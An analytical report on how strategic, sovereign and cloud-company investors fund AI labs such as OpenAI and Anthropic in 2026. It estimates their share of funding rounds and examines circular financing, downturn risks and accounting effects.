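Defenders of strategic investors can also question the distinction between returns and side benefits. To Nvidia's shareholders, a dollar of profit on chips is worth as much as a dollar gained on Anthropic's shares. If Nvidia makes $3 billion on the chips and loses $2 billion on the shares, they have no reason to care which part of the deal made the money.

This argument is a good defence against the charge that such investors waste money, but it does much less to show that their money leaves the race unchanged. The lab still received money that an investor with no chips to sell would have refused to provide. A company that counts its chip profits as a return will eventually stop funding the lab, but later than an investor who has only the shares.

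Because Nvidia's margin is high, it could lose a lot on the shares and still come out ahead. It makes about 75 cents of gross profit per dollar of sales, so an investment that loses $2 billion on the shares has to generate only $2.7 billion of extra sales to make up for the loss. That helps explain why Bloomberg's *Nvidia Spent $70 Billion on Corporate Deals to Fuel Chip Demand* (2026) presents the share purchases as part of an effort to keep Nvidia's dominance in AI chips.

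However, an investment can't easily create extra sales when chips are scarce. On the November 2025 call, an analyst observed that Nvidia was describing itself as sold out. A year later Colette Kress, its interim chief executive, was offering capital to suppliers so that they could build faster. As long as Nvidia can sell every chip it makes, a chip sold to Anthropic is mostly one that another customer doesn't get. The investment may still keep a customer away from rival chips, but it adds little to Nvidia's sales today. If demand weakened and chips went unsold, the same investment could create extra sales, though perhaps at a lower margin. Nvidia's conduct during a shortage may therefore be a poor guide to what it would do in a glut.

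Nvidia's shareholders also have less need for it to buy lab shares on their behalf now that Anthropic is listed, because they can use cash they receive from Nvidia to buy Anthropic directly. Osmonbekov reports that in nine months Nvidia spent $58.1 billion on other companies' shares and $61.2 billion buying back its own. Nvidia does better by holding lab shares itself only if it gets them on better terms or gains something else from the relationship.

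The defence fits governments less well than companies. A state may value influence in Washington, but nobody can add influence to a dividend.

### The rounds before the boom

We cannot tell from popular demand in November 2026 who would have funded Anthropic in 2023 or 2024, but some investors who wanted only returns had certainly invested before the listing. The venture firms Menlo and Lightspeed now hold stakes of about $25 billion each (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic IPO leaves Menlo and Lightspeed with $25bn stakes each*).

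Notable Capital's purchase better shows how risky this looked at the time. In March 2025, the firm joined a round that raised $3.5 billion and valued Anthropic at $61.5 billion, the highest valuation at which it had invested in 25 years. Anthropic was well behind OpenAI, and DeepSeek had just released a strong competing model. Notable still put in about a tenth of the American part of its fund.

So investors seeking returns were willing to buy even then, but it is less clear that they had enough money. Amazon's early instalments, about $8 billion in total, were more than twice the size of that whole round. Without them, Anthropic might have found other investors, sold its shares at a lower price, or trained smaller models and never become the company that drew $500 billion in orders. Strategic money could therefore have added a contender to the race even if Anthropic needed it for only a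 year or two.

OpenAI has yet to face the same test. Pereira expects it to list early in 2027. Its losses are still about as large as its revenue, so ordinary investors will have to decide whether to fund those losses.

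## The view that strategic money fails in a downturn

A lab that runs short of money in a slump will probably turn first to the backers with the most to lose from its failure. On the third view, many of those backers will have little to give because the slump will have hurt them too. Labs would then have spent more during the boom because of these backers' money, and would have to cut back more when the boom ended.

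Most of the argument for this view comes from central banks and the International Monetary Fund (IMF). They want to know whether a fall in AI shares could damage banks and markets, so their warnings bear only indirectly on the race between labs.

### The official warnings

The warnings became sharper during 2026. In January, economists at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, called the risks to financial stability moderate in *Financing the AI boom* (2026). But they thought the boom depended on AI firms meeting high expectations for earnings. In April the IMF noted that some AI firms relied increasingly on circular financing, but thought the effect on financial stability was modest for the time being. By October it named a fall in AI shares and debt as one of three main dangers to markets.

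The IMF examined 14 publicly disclosed deals made since 2023 for its October report. *IMF says $1.4tn in circular AI deals could deepen a market correction* (Stan, 2026) reports that investors led by the big cloud companies put about $300 billion of equity into financially weaker AI firms, alongside $650 billion of debt. The recipients carry about half of that debt. In return for the funding, the investors secured promises of $1.4 trillion in future revenue. A month later, the IMF's head, Kristalina Georgieva, put circular financing at just over $1 trillion (EconoTimes, *IMF Chief Warns AI Financing Loop Tops $1 Trillion, Risks Growth*, 2026).

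In *The World Can't Afford to Get AI Wrong*, Georgieva (2026) lists events that could start a slump, including disappointing revenue and alarming incidents involving frontier models. If she is right, a lab that hurried and caused an accident could cut off funding for its rivals as well as itself.

In its annual report in June, the BIS warned more strongly that disappointing returns could cause "a sudden pullback in financing" and a long investment bust, according to Fortune (2026). Axios' *The AI boom's historical warning* (2026) adds that the BIS compared AI with canals, railways and the internet, where investment booms ended in recessions. The BIS also said that companies disclose the terms of circular deals poorly and may pledge the same asset more than once, Quartz (2026) reports. In a slump, a lender in such a deal could find that another lender has a claim on the same chips.

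Officials are less worried about banks than these quotations suggest. In July the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) described a scenario in which AI valuations collapsed and American shares fell 45% over six quarters, and concluded that British banks had already passed tests at least as severe. But a lab needs investors to buy its new shares, and they could stop buying in a slump that every bank survived.

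### How wrong-way risk works

The IMF calls the danger in these deals wrong-way risk, meaning that the investments "depreciate in value precisely when future revenue streams tied to them are impaired". The IMF is describing the supplier's losses, but the lab is also exposed, because its backer becomes poorer just when the lab needs help.

Suppose businesses decide that AI is worth less than they expected. The labs' revenue falls short, so they need more outside money and order fewer chips. The chip maker's sales fall, but it still has to pay its engineers and its interest, so its profit falls by a larger percentage than its sales. Its shares in the labs lose value, and the labs may not repay what they owe it. A contract that obliges a lab to keep buying doesn't help much if the lab can't pay. Vamvakidis and Wu (2026), in *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and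 Cyberattacks*, describe these losses on revenue, shares and debt as parts of a single event.

Suppose two hypothetical backers each have sales of $100 billion a year, spend half of that making their goods, and have $20 billion in fixed costs and $20 billion in savings. The first makes AI chips and keeps its savings in AI shares. The second sells medicines and keeps its savings in government bonds. AI spending and AI share prices then both fall by 50%.

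| $ billion | Either backer before | Chip maker after | Medicine maker after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 100 | 50 | 100 |
| Cost of goods | 50 | 25 | 50 |
| Fixed costs | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Left over | 30 | 5 | 30 |
| Savings | 20 | 10 | 20 |
| Most it could pay | 50 | 15 | 50 |

A 50% fall in AI spending has cut what the chip maker can pay by 70%. If the lab needs $20 billion because other investors have left, the chip maker cannot provide it even by spending everything it has, while the medicine maker can provide it and still have $30 billion left.

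Most cloud companies lie somewhere between these two. Let X be a backer's sales, m the share of sales left after the cost of goods, F its fixed costs, a the share of sales that depends on AI, and f the fall in AI spending. The income left over is then

mX(1 − af) − F.

For the chip maker, *a* is 1, which gives $5 billion. For a cloud company with the same costs and 30% of its sales in AI, the result is $22.5 billion, a fall of a quarter.

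Nvidia is much stronger than the chip maker in the table. If its sales halved and its margin held, its gross profit would fall from about $87 billion a quarter to about $43 billion, still roughly four times OpenAI's recent quarterly loss. Its margin would probably fall in a glut, and it has operating costs and taxes to pay, but it could still afford to rescue a lab.

### A bigger boom and a harder stop

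Supplier money can enlarge a boom because some of it comes back to the supplier, which can then invest it again. Suppose labs receive $10 billion a year from customers and ordinary investors and spend it all on chips. If the chip maker invests 40 cents of every dollar of sales in the labs, and they spend that on chips too, total chip spending is $10 billion / (1 − 0.4), or about $16.7 billion a year.

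Now the outside money halves to $5 billion, and the chip maker, short of cash, reinvests only 20 cents per dollar. The labs' spending falls by about 63%, to 5/(1 − 0.2), or $6.25 billion. If the chip maker had never invested, spending would have fallen by only 50%, but to a lower level of $5 billion.

The labs end up worse off than that only if they carry obligations over from the boom. If they owe $2 billion a year on old debts, only $3 billion of the outside money is left for chips, and total spending falls to $3.75 billion. This view therefore depends on the debts and fixed purchase commitments that came with strategic money. Without them, the money would make a slump steeper but would not leave the labs with less than if they had never taken it.

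*The AI investment race*, a BIS working paper from July 2026, models the boom as a contest in which companies spend to win a market. It estimates that they invest about 1.5 times the efficient amount, or about three times the efficient amount where demand responds less to price. It also finds that a larger boom leads to a deeper bust, and that rushing to commit early through debt and circular deals makes a bust more likely. The overinvestment estimate supports the view that strategic money speeds up the race. But "efficient" here is an economic standard, and an economically efficient level of spending could still be too fast for safety.

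### Borrowed money and guarantees

A backer that has borrowed may have to sell when it would rather wait. Suppose an investor owns $100 billion of AI shares and owes $40 billion, and its lenders require the debt to be no more than half the value of the shares. If the shares fall to $50 billion, the investor has to sell $30 billion of them to repay its lenders, leaving it with $20 billion of shares and $10 billion of debt. An investor that might have rescued AI companies is now selling, which pushes the price down for everyone else. SoftBank, which borrowed to invest in OpenAI, is the backer most exposed to this risk.

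The cloud companies have mostly borrowed more safely. The Bank of England notes that the debt behind AI investment has tended to run for more than ten years, so most of it will not fall due during a slump. Their future payment commitments are a greater weakness. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports the Bank's estimate that the largest cloud and technology companies have more than $4 trillion of debts and commitments that don't appear on their balance sheets.

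Some of these promises are guarantees, which cost a company almost nothing during a boom but require payment when a project fails. BIS's *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (2026) describes the wider practice of borrowing through separate companies and identifies guarantees as one way a shock could spread. If a lab's data centre project failed, a supplier that had guaranteed it would have to pay the project's lenders before it could give the lab new money. Nvidia considered a $250 billion guarantee of this kind for OpenAI's Ohio project.

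### When one person decides

A ruler, a founder or a powerful chief executive can change an investment policy quickly and alone, while a pension fund usually needs a committee to do it. Nvidia planned to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, for example, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, backed away from the plan within five months.

Suppose a lab gets all its money from one backer, with a 10% chance that the backer will withdraw this year. A second lab gets the same total from ten backers, each with a 10% chance of withdrawing. On average, both labs lose a tenth of their money. But the first has a one in ten chance of losing everything, while for the second that chance is one in ten billion if the backers decide independently. In a slump they wouldn't decide independently, because they would all be reading the same bad news, so the second lab is less safe than this suggests.

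Concentrated power can also help a lab, because a founder who believes in AI can keep paying after a committee would have stopped. The argument therefore shows that the money is unpredictable, but not that investors will withdraw it early. The Bank of England has a related concern about the cloud companies. It says the AI supply chain depends on the investment decisions of just five firms, whose spending provides revenue for chip makers and whose data centres the labs need.

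### Being able to pay and wanting to

A backer must have the money, and it must also think the investment worthwhile. Let M be the most it can raise after meeting its own obligations. It will pay I only if

M ≥ I and R + S ≥ I,

where R is the financial return and S the side benefit. The first condition is its ability to pay and the second its willingness. A backer's staying power depends on both.

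For a chip maker, a slump lowers M and R, but its effect on S is less clear. Profit per chip may fall, but a chip maker with unsold stock gains more from keeping a customer in business, because it has no other buyer for those chips. It may therefore be most willing to help when it has the least money to do so. A Gulf ruler, by contrast, might have plenty of money but decide to spend it at home. Outsiders can estimate a company's ability to pay from its accounts, but they usually learn whether a backer is willing only when it has to choose.

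Contracts can let strategic investors withhold money in a downturn. Google can make part of its commitment to Anthropic depend on revenue targets, so a collapse in Anthropic's sales could stop that money just when the company needed it.

### The reply

Defenders of strategic money can answer that its largest sources don't resemble the chip maker in the example. Amazon, Google and Microsoft earn most of their profit from products such as advertising, shopping, office software and ordinary cloud services. The Bank of England says most of the five big cloud and technology companies have low debt ratios and credit ratings of AA- or better. State funds have no depositors who can demand their money back, so they can hold a falling investment for years.

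The cloud companies' free cash flow, the cash left after they pay for new buildings and equipment, is shrinking because they are building so much. The Bank of England warns that the decline makes them depend more on lenders. In a slump they could build less, and cancelling even part of a year's construction could free enough cash to support a lab, though their existing commitments limit how quickly they can cut. But a company that had lost enough faith in AI to stop building might not want to put the savings into a lab.

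The reply is also incomplete for state funds. The government that owns a fund can ask for the money back, and Gulf budgets depend on oil. If an AI bust caused a wider recession, as the BIS thinks earlier investment booms did, demand for oil would fall. Gulf money would then carry some wrong-way risk, though less than a chip maker's money would.

### Evidence from a slump

Large investments during a boom fit both this view and the view that strategic money prolongs the race. The two views differ on what happens when share prices fall and financial investors hold back. If strategic money prolongs the race, strategic investors should supply a growing share of the labs' funds. If it fails in a downturn, their share should shrink, with chip makers and indebted investors leaving before the cloud companies. The strongest evidence that it prolongs the race would be a new investment that no contract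 required, made when financial investors had refused to invest.

The fall in technology shares in November 2026 did not test this view. Morningstar reports that companies on the Nasdaq lost more than $4 trillion of market value in a single week. Anthropic's suppliers bought shares in its listing that week, but they had already agreed to do so, and ordinary investors were eager to buy too. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) for November found that the market swings had spread little to other markets, and prices soon recovered part of the loss. A test would require a slump long enough for a lab to run short of money and have to ask its investors for more.

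## How much of the labs' money comes from strategic and sovereign investors

Strategic and sovereign investors supplied somewhere between 29% and 55% of the money that OpenAI and Anthropic raised in their four big funding rounds of 2026. The range is wide because the labs rarely publish what each investor paid, and because people can reasonably count the same money in different ways. Even a rough figure is a useful baseline for judging how the share changes in a slump.

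Let P be the money from strategic and sovereign investors and Q the money from everyone else. The share is then

P / (P + Q).

Leaving a doubtful promise out of P but not out of the total makes the share look too small.

### What to count

Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank accounted for $110 billion, or 90%, of OpenAI's $122 billion round of March 2026. Amazon's share was $50 billion, and Nvidia's and SoftBank's were $30 billion each, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI closes record $122 billion round at $852 billion valuation* (2026) reports that the other $12 billion came from a broader group of investors.

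OpenAI had not received all of this money. In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) called the $122 billion "committed capital". Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI raises 110 billion in largest ever private tech funding round* explains that Amazon initially committed only $15 billion. The other $35 billion depends on OpenAI going public or reaching a technological milestone, and OpenAI has not yet gone public. Without the $35 billion, the three companies supplied $75 billion of $87 billion, or 86%. Their share changes little because the $35 billion is subtracted from both figures, but Amazon drops from the largest investor in the round to the third largest.

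A tally of promises can also include the same money twice, once when an investor pledges it and again when the lab receives it. Anthropic's $65 billion round of May 2026 included $15 billion that cloud companies had already promised, so a total based on press announcements would include that $15 billion twice.

Reclassifying SoftBank makes a larger difference. One could fairly call it a financial investor, and doing so lowers the strategic share of the OpenAI round from 90% to 66%. Leaving out Amazon's conditional money as well lowers it to 52%.

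SoftBank has also borrowed to invest in OpenAI. To judge who keeps a lab going, it makes more sense to assign money to whoever decides where it goes than to whoever lent it. Here that is SoftBank, which chose OpenAI and will decide whether to join its next round. If lenders provided half of SoftBank's $30 billion, counting that half as ordinary finance would put the strategic share at 78%.

The same rule helps with MGX, whose fund holds mostly outsiders' money. If MGX buys $1 billion of a lab's shares through that fund, Abu Dhabi may have supplied very little of the cash, so the purchase counts as mostly private money if classified by source, but as entirely sovereign if classified by who chose the investment. Some observers treat MGX as an ordinary institution anyway. 界面's *Anthropic创纪录IPO助阿布扎比AI投资机构MGX浮盈200亿美元* (2026), a Chinese news report on the Anthropic listing, ranks it among the company's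 largest institutional investors and puts strategic shareholders in a separate category. How MGX is classified has mattered little so far, because its known contributions are small beside those of Amazon, Google or Nvidia.

GIC and Temasek count as sovereign investors because Singapore's government owns them, but they have no obvious aim in AI besides returns, so a measure of politically motivated investment should exclude them.

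Investors can pay in computing time as well as cash. Suppose a lab raises $10 billion in cash from pension funds and receives cloud credits with a list price of $10 billion, which cost the cloud company $6 billion to provide. The cloud company's share of the funding is 50% if the credits are valued at list price, 38% if they are valued at cost, and zero if only cash counts. List price overstates the contribution if the lab could have bought the same computing at a discount. Counting only cash understates it, because the lab would otherwise have had to pay for the computing. Announcements also list investments and purchases together. The OpenAI round came with large infrastructure deals with Nvidia and Amazon, but OpenAI is the buyer in those deals, so they count toward neither the strategic money nor the total raised.

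The seven technology companies that bought Anthropic shares alongside its public offering provided 22% of the new money. Adding the full $42 billion of credit from Broadcom would raise the strategic share to 43%. But unused credit is closer to an overdraft limit than to money raised, and a lab has to repay whatever it uses, so equity and credit are easier to understand as separate totals.

One could go further and subtract what Anthropic pays back to its investors, although it gets computing for that money and would have had to pay somebody for it. According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), about $70.7 billion of Anthropic's contractual commitments falls due in the twelve months after September 2026. Its suppliers will therefore collect far more in that year than the $26 billion that the seven companies invested, so by this measure they provide no funding.

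### Round by round

The table below covers equity, including notes that convert into shares. The low estimate treats SoftBank as a financial investor, leaves out Amazon's conditional $35 billion, and includes only investors whose amounts are known at least roughly. The high estimate treats SoftBank as strategic and includes conditional money, earlier pledges that may have arrived in a round, and guesses for state funds and suppliers that took part without publishing an amount. Both estimates count previously promised money in the round where the lab received it.

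| Round | Total, $bn | Low | High | Main reason for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's early payments to Anthropic, from 2023 | 8 | 100% | 100% | No gap: a single investor |
| OpenAI, October 2024 and March 2025 | 46.6 | 0% | 74% | SoftBank |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | 30 | 1% | 53% | Nvidia's and Microsoft's pledges |
| OpenAI, March 2026 | 122 | 52% | 91% | SoftBank and Amazon's conditions |
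| Anthropic, May 2026 | 65 | 23% | 40% | Memory makers and state funds |
| Anthropic, November 2026 | 117.6 | 22% | 26% | MGX's purchase |

A low estimate near zero means that the amounts are missing. It doesn't mean that strategic investors stayed away.

The Energy Mag's *OpenAI Closes $122B Raise at $852B Value as AI Capex Surge Accelerates* (2026) reports that OpenAI raised $6.6 billion in October 2024 and $40 billion in March 2025. SoftBank has invested $64.6 billion in OpenAI in total, including $30 billion in the 2026 round, which leaves $34.6 billion for everything earlier. If all of that went into the 2024 and 2025 rounds, SoftBank supplied 74% of them. The true share could be lower, since SoftBank could have spent some of the money on shares from employees or other existing holders, which brings OpenAI no money.

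Anthropic's $30 billion round of February 2026 is the hardest to estimate. GIC (2026) announced that it led the round with the investment firm Coatue, but didn't disclose how much either invested. MGX was in talks to provide "hundreds of millions of dollars", according to Bloomberg's *MGX Said to Near Investment in Anthropic’s $20 Billion Fundraise* (2026). That would have been between 1% and 3% of the total.

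The largest uncertainty in that round is how much Nvidia and Microsoft paid. Three months earlier, Nvidia had pledged up to $10 billion and Microsoft up to $5 billion. The financial news site Caproasia reports that those pledges valued Anthropic at $350 billion. The February round valued it at the same $350 billion before the $30 billion of new money, and $380 billion after, which suggests that Nvidia and Microsoft paid at least part of their pledges in this round. If they paid everything and MGX added close to $1 billion, the strategic share was 53%. Another $3 billion from GIC would have made it 63%.

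The high estimate for OpenAI's March 2026 round is 91% instead of 90% because Microsoft, MGX and Temasek also took part. Individuals who invested through banks provided more than $3 billion of the last $12 billion. If the 25 remaining investors that OpenAI named split the rest equally, each would have provided about $360 million, or $1.1 billion for these three together. This assumption is crude, but even a much larger guess would hardly change the result, because Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank provided most of the money.

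Anthropic's next round was more mixed. It raised $65 billion in May, of which $15 billion (23%) came from cloud companies, including $5 billion from Amazon (GIC, 2026). GIC also names three memory chip makers (Micron, Samsung and SK hynix) and three state investors (MGX, Temasek and GIC itself), but doesn't say how much each invested. Zawya's *Qatar’s QIA doubles down on Anthropic in $65bln funding round* reports that Qatar's sovereign fund also took part. If these seven and the 25 financial investors on GIC's list contributed equally to the other $50 billion, the seven supplied $10.9 billion, which brings the strategic share to 40%. That is probably too high, because the four lead investors were all financial investors, and lead investors usually contribute more than the rest.

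The table omits Anthropic's $3.5 billion round in March 2025, its $13 billion round later that year, and xAI's $20 billion round. GIC calls its part of the $13 billion round significant but does not say how much it paid. Varghese names MGX as an investor in the xAI round, and Semafor's *UAE ups pre-IPO stake in Anthropic* (2026) lists Qatar's fund and the Saudi state-backed company HUMAIN among xAI's backers, but neither report gives the amounts. Gulf money clearly matters to xAI, but its share of the round could be anywhere from a tenth to more than half.

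Across the four estimated rounds of 2026, the low figures add up to $86 billion of $300 billion, or 29%. The high figures add up to $184 billion of $335 billion, or 55%. Part of Microsoft's pledge may be in both the February and May figures, which would make the high total slightly too large. Two-thirds of the $98 billion difference depends on whether SoftBank is classed as a strategic investor in OpenAI and whether Amazon's conditional money for OpenAI is counted.

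### A check on the totals

Running totals for each lab avoid having to match payments to rounds, and they include investments made between rounds. By Lichtenberg's figures, Amazon had put about $18 billion into Anthropic and Google about $23 billion before the November offering, together 29% of the $141 billion Anthropic had raised by then. After the offering, Amazon, Google and the other six companies in the private sale had supplied $67 billion of about $259 billion, or 26%. If Nvidia and Microsoft also paid their earlier pledges in full, the share rises to 32%. Counting state funds and the memory makers' purchases in May would raise it further.

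At OpenAI the share is much higher. It raised $168.6 billion in the three rounds since October 2024. Amazon and Nvidia promised $80 billion of that, or 47%, and counting SoftBank's $64.6 billion as strategic would bring the share to 86%. Without Amazon's conditional money, the share is 34% excluding SoftBank and 82% including it. OpenAI is now raising another $30 billion, which Dina (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO seeks up to $64.4B at a $1.4 trillion valuation*, describes as probably its last private round. Even if financial investors provided all of it, the strategic share including SoftBank would fall only from 86% to 73%.

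Strategic money is therefore most concentrated at OpenAI, the lab that most needs outside funding. This fits the view that strategic investors keep the race going, but the pattern would be the same if investors of every kind favoured OpenAI and the richest of them invested the most.

### Labs with a rich parent

Alphabet funds Google DeepMind from its own cash and borrowing, so the lab does not hold funding rounds. A parent company is in a sense the most strategic investor of all, since it owns the lab's products and receives all the benefits from them. But this is also ordinary spending on its own business, and no outside investor decides each year whether to keep funding the lab.

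Including such spending could change the industry's figures a lot. If Alphabet spent $50 billion on Google DeepMind in 2026, adding that to the four rounds as strategic money would raise the range from 29–55% to 39–61%. The $50 billion is illustrative, and a real figure would depend on how much of Alphabet's data centre spending one assigned to DeepMind rather than to search, advertising and cloud customers.

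For xAI, the effect could be the opposite. Its parent, SpaceX, raised $75 billion in a public offering in June 2026. If all of that counted as money for xAI, and all the buyers as financial investors, the range for 2026 would fall to 23–45%. This exaggerates the effect, because SpaceX also has to pay for rockets and satellites. Comparing labs that raise their own money, and treating those with rich parents separately, avoids both problems.

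### Anthropic's offering in detail

Anthropic's listing in November 2026 is the best documented of these rounds. Anthropic sold 1,103,351,354 new shares to the public at $83 each, for $91.6 billion. Existing shareholders sold another 23.6 million shares in the same offering and kept the proceeds of about $2 billion. Seven technology companies bought 313,253,007 shares for $26.0 billion in a private sale at the same price.

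| Buyer | Paid to Anthropic, $bn | Promised earlier? |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 10 | Yes |
| AMD | 2.5 | Yes |
| Broadcom | about 1 | No |
| Nvidia, Microsoft, Micron and TSMC together | about 12.5 | Apparently not |
| Buyers in the public offering | 91.6 | No |

Anthropic received $117.6 billion, at least 22.1% of it from strategic investors. If we include the $2 billion that buyers paid to existing shareholders, the minimum share falls to 21.8%.

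Public reports do not give separate amounts for the last four companies in the private sale. Dina reports that TSMC planned to invest up to $1 billion across Anthropic and OpenAI, so Nvidia, Microsoft and Micron must have paid at least $11.5 billion between them. Dina also says that Google, Nvidia and AMD led the group. If that means they were the three largest buyers, Microsoft and Micron each paid at most AMD's $2.5 billion, and Nvidia paid at least $6.5 billion.

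The seven companies do not all gain from Anthropic in the same way. Zinner notes that five of them already sell it chips or computing capacity, directly or through partners, while Micron and TSMC make memory and chips for the whole industry. The side benefit to Micron and TSMC depends more on how much all the labs spend than on whether Anthropic beats its rivals.

MGX also bought shares in the public offering, though the amount is unknown. About 98 cents of each dollar spent there went to Anthropic, so every $1 billion from MGX would add about 0.8 percentage points to the strategic share. A purchase of $5 billion, much larger than the sums MGX discussed in February, would raise the share to 26%. Other state funds may have bought shares as well. But strategic and sovereign investors would have had to buy about $33 billion of shares in the public offering to supply half of the new money. Investors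 with no side benefit therefore probably provided most of the new money.

Google's and AMD's purchases in the offering, however, replaced money that Anthropic might have received later with money it received at once. Google had already agreed to provide another $20 billion on certain conditions, and its $10 billion purchase reduced that to $10 billion. AMD had pledged in July to invest up to $5 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Lists About $2.5 Billion AMD Stock Purchase* (2026), and its purchase used up half of that.

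Removing this $12.5 billion from both numbers leaves $13.5 billion of newly promised strategic money out of $105.1 billion, or 13%. Counting a $5 billion purchase by MGX would raise the share to 18%. The 22% figure better measures where Anthropic's cash came from that week, and the 13% figure better measures how much suppliers had newly decided to invest. Neither includes the notes that Amazon converted into shares at the listing, because Amazon had paid for them years earlier.

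Public demand also affected the strategic share. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a plan to sell 801 million new shares at $70 to $78 each. That would have raised $56 billion to $63 billion from the public, and the seven companies' $26 billion would have been 29% to 32% of the total. Anthropic then sold more shares at a higher price, and the strategic share fell to 22%, although the seven companies paid exactly what they had agreed to. In a weak market, the strategic share would rise simply because the public bought less, so the rise would be good evidence only if the amount strategic investors paid did not fall too.

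### Owning the company and paying for it

An investor's share of a lab's funding can be very different from its share of the company. After the offering, Amazon held 14.6% of Anthropic's outstanding stock and Google held 13.4%, before the underwriters sold extra shares that slightly diluted both stakes. Amazon had provided only about 7% of all the money Anthropic had ever raised, and none of the money in the offering, but it bought much of its stake when the shares were cheap. It would own 23.6% if all its remaining notes converted, but it cannot convert them for now because the terms allow conversion only while its stake is 12% or less.

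Google invested much of its money in Anthropic later and at higher prices. It had supplied about 13% of the company's total funding, nearly the same as its share of the stock.

The seven companies in the private sale provided 22% of the new money but received shares equal to only 2.3% of Anthropic. They had agreed to invest a fixed dollar amount, so the higher price bought them fewer shares. capefearadvisors calculates that they received about 38 million fewer than they would have at $74, the middle of the planned range. The same price rise added $16.6 billion to the value of the shares due to Amazon under its notes, because the number of those shares was fixed in advance.

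MGX's $20 billion gain implies that it owned at least 1.5% of Anthropic after the first day of trading, since a stake must be worth more than the gain on it. Unlike Amazon, SoftBank has a smaller share of its lab's ownership than of its funding. SoftBank's $64.6 billion equals 38% of what OpenAI raised in the three rounds since October 2024, but SoftBank owns about 13% of the company.

Ownership shows who profits if a lab succeeds and who has an old stake to protect in a rescue, but it is a poor measure of which investors the lab depends on to pay for its next model. In November, for example, Amazon held the largest stake of any investor in Anthropic but contributed no new cash.

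### When a small share matters more than a large one

Strategic investors' share of a lab's funding doesn't show how much the lab depends on them. Suppose a lab needs $10 billion for a new data centre and a chip maker provides $9 billion of it. The strategic share is 90%, but if pension funds would have invested the same amount on the same terms, the lab could have built the data centre without the chip maker. If pension funds will provide only $9 billion and the chip maker adds the last $1 billion, which the lab can't raise elsewhere, the strategic share is only 10%, but the lab can't build the data centre without it.

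Amazon's investment in Anthropic may be a case of the second kind. Amazon's first payment was $1.25 billion, according to the data site Kando, which is about 0.5% of everything Anthropic has raised since. Anthropic had far fewer investors to turn to in 2023, so that payment could have mattered more to its survival than the $10 billion Google paid in November 2026.

The OpenAI round is harder to interpret. Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank had committed their $110 billion by February, and the other investors added only $12 billion by the end of March. Perhaps few financial investors wanted shares at a valuation of $852 billion, and the round would have been far smaller without the three companies. Or perhaps many did, and OpenAI gave most of the shares to companies that could also supply chips and data centres. Either could explain why strategic investors supplied 90% of the money. Telling which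 is right would require knowing how many orders OpenAI turned away and at what price, which a private company has no duty to publish.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Names Seven Buyers for Conditional $26 Billion Placement* (2026) reports that the seven suppliers in Anthropic's private sale had to buy only if the public offering went ahead. If ordinary investors had refused to buy and the listing had collapsed, the suppliers could have kept their $26 billion.

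## Cloud companies that invest in labs and are paid back in cloud sales

By November 2026 Amazon had invested about $18 billion in Anthropic, and Anthropic had promised to spend at least $110 billion on Amazon's cloud. Critics of such deals say that cloud companies are buying their own sales. The lab does get computing power for its money, which it uses to train models and serve customers. It is harder to work out how much the investor has given up for its shares, and whether the lab ends up with more compute than it would have had anyway.

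### Following one payment

Suppose a cloud company buys $10 billion of new shares in a lab, and the lab agrees to spend $10 billion on the company's cloud over five years. Supplying that compute costs the company $6 billion.

Buying the shares reduces the company's cash by $10 billion but leaves its profit unchanged, because the company has swapped one asset for another. The lab's promise enters the company's backlog, which is the value of services that customers have contracted to buy but not yet received. The lab then pays $2 billion a year, and the company reports revenue as it supplies the compute.

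| $ billion | When it buys the shares | Each year | After five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment for shares | −10 | 0 | −10 |
| Cloud revenue | 0 | 2 | 10 |
| Cost of supplying compute | 0 | −1.2 | −6 |
| Change in cash | −10 | 0.8 | −6 |
| Reported profit | 0 | 0.8 | 4 |

After five years the company has reported $4 billion of profit but has $6 billion less cash than when it started, because it still lists its shares in the lab as an asset worth $10 billion. If the lab then fails, the company writes off the shares and has lost $6 billion on the deal overall. Because the profit appears early and any loss comes later, these deals can make a cloud company's results look better than they are during a boom.

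American accounting rules limit the effect. A company that pays a customer more for shares than they are worth generally has to treat the excess as a discount on its services. If the shares in the example were worth only $8 billion, the company could report only $8 billion of revenue. But a private lab's shares have no market price, and the best evidence of their value may be a funding round that the cloud company itself joined.

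Outsiders can seldom trace a payment from start to finish. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared Anthropic's prospectus with its partners' filings and found 18 relationships, only four of which both sides named. Amazon and Anthropic report values for the same convertible notes that differ by $15.7 billion. The effect on backlogs is easier to see. Sean (2026) calculates in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* that Anthropic's $110 billion minimum commitment equals about 19% of the backlog at Amazon's cloud business.

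### What the shares cost the investor

In the example, the company gets shares priced at $10 billion for $6 billion, but only if its machines would otherwise have stood idle. If another customer would have paid $10 billion for the same compute, the company would have ended up with $4 billion more cash than it started with had it not made the deal. The deal instead leaves it with $6 billion less, so the shares cost it the full $10 billion.

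Most cases fall somewhere between these two. If q is the share of the capacity that other customers would have bought at the same price, the shares cost, in billions of dollars,

6 + 4q.

When q is one half, the shares cost the cloud company $8 billion. In the earlier test, R + S ≥ I, the price I is $10 billion and the side benefit S is $4(1 − q) billion. If its machines would otherwise sit idle (q = 0), the cloud company should accept shares worth as little as $6 billion. If it could sell everything to other customers (q = 1), it should demand shares worth at least $10 billion, as a pension fund would.

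The cost can exceed $10 billion if other customers would have paid more than the lab does. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, obtained internal documents from Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. The FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) reports that some of the labs' discounts were significantly larger than some advertised discounts. FTC staff did not know what discounts other large customers had negotiated privately, so they could not say how much the cloud companies had given up.

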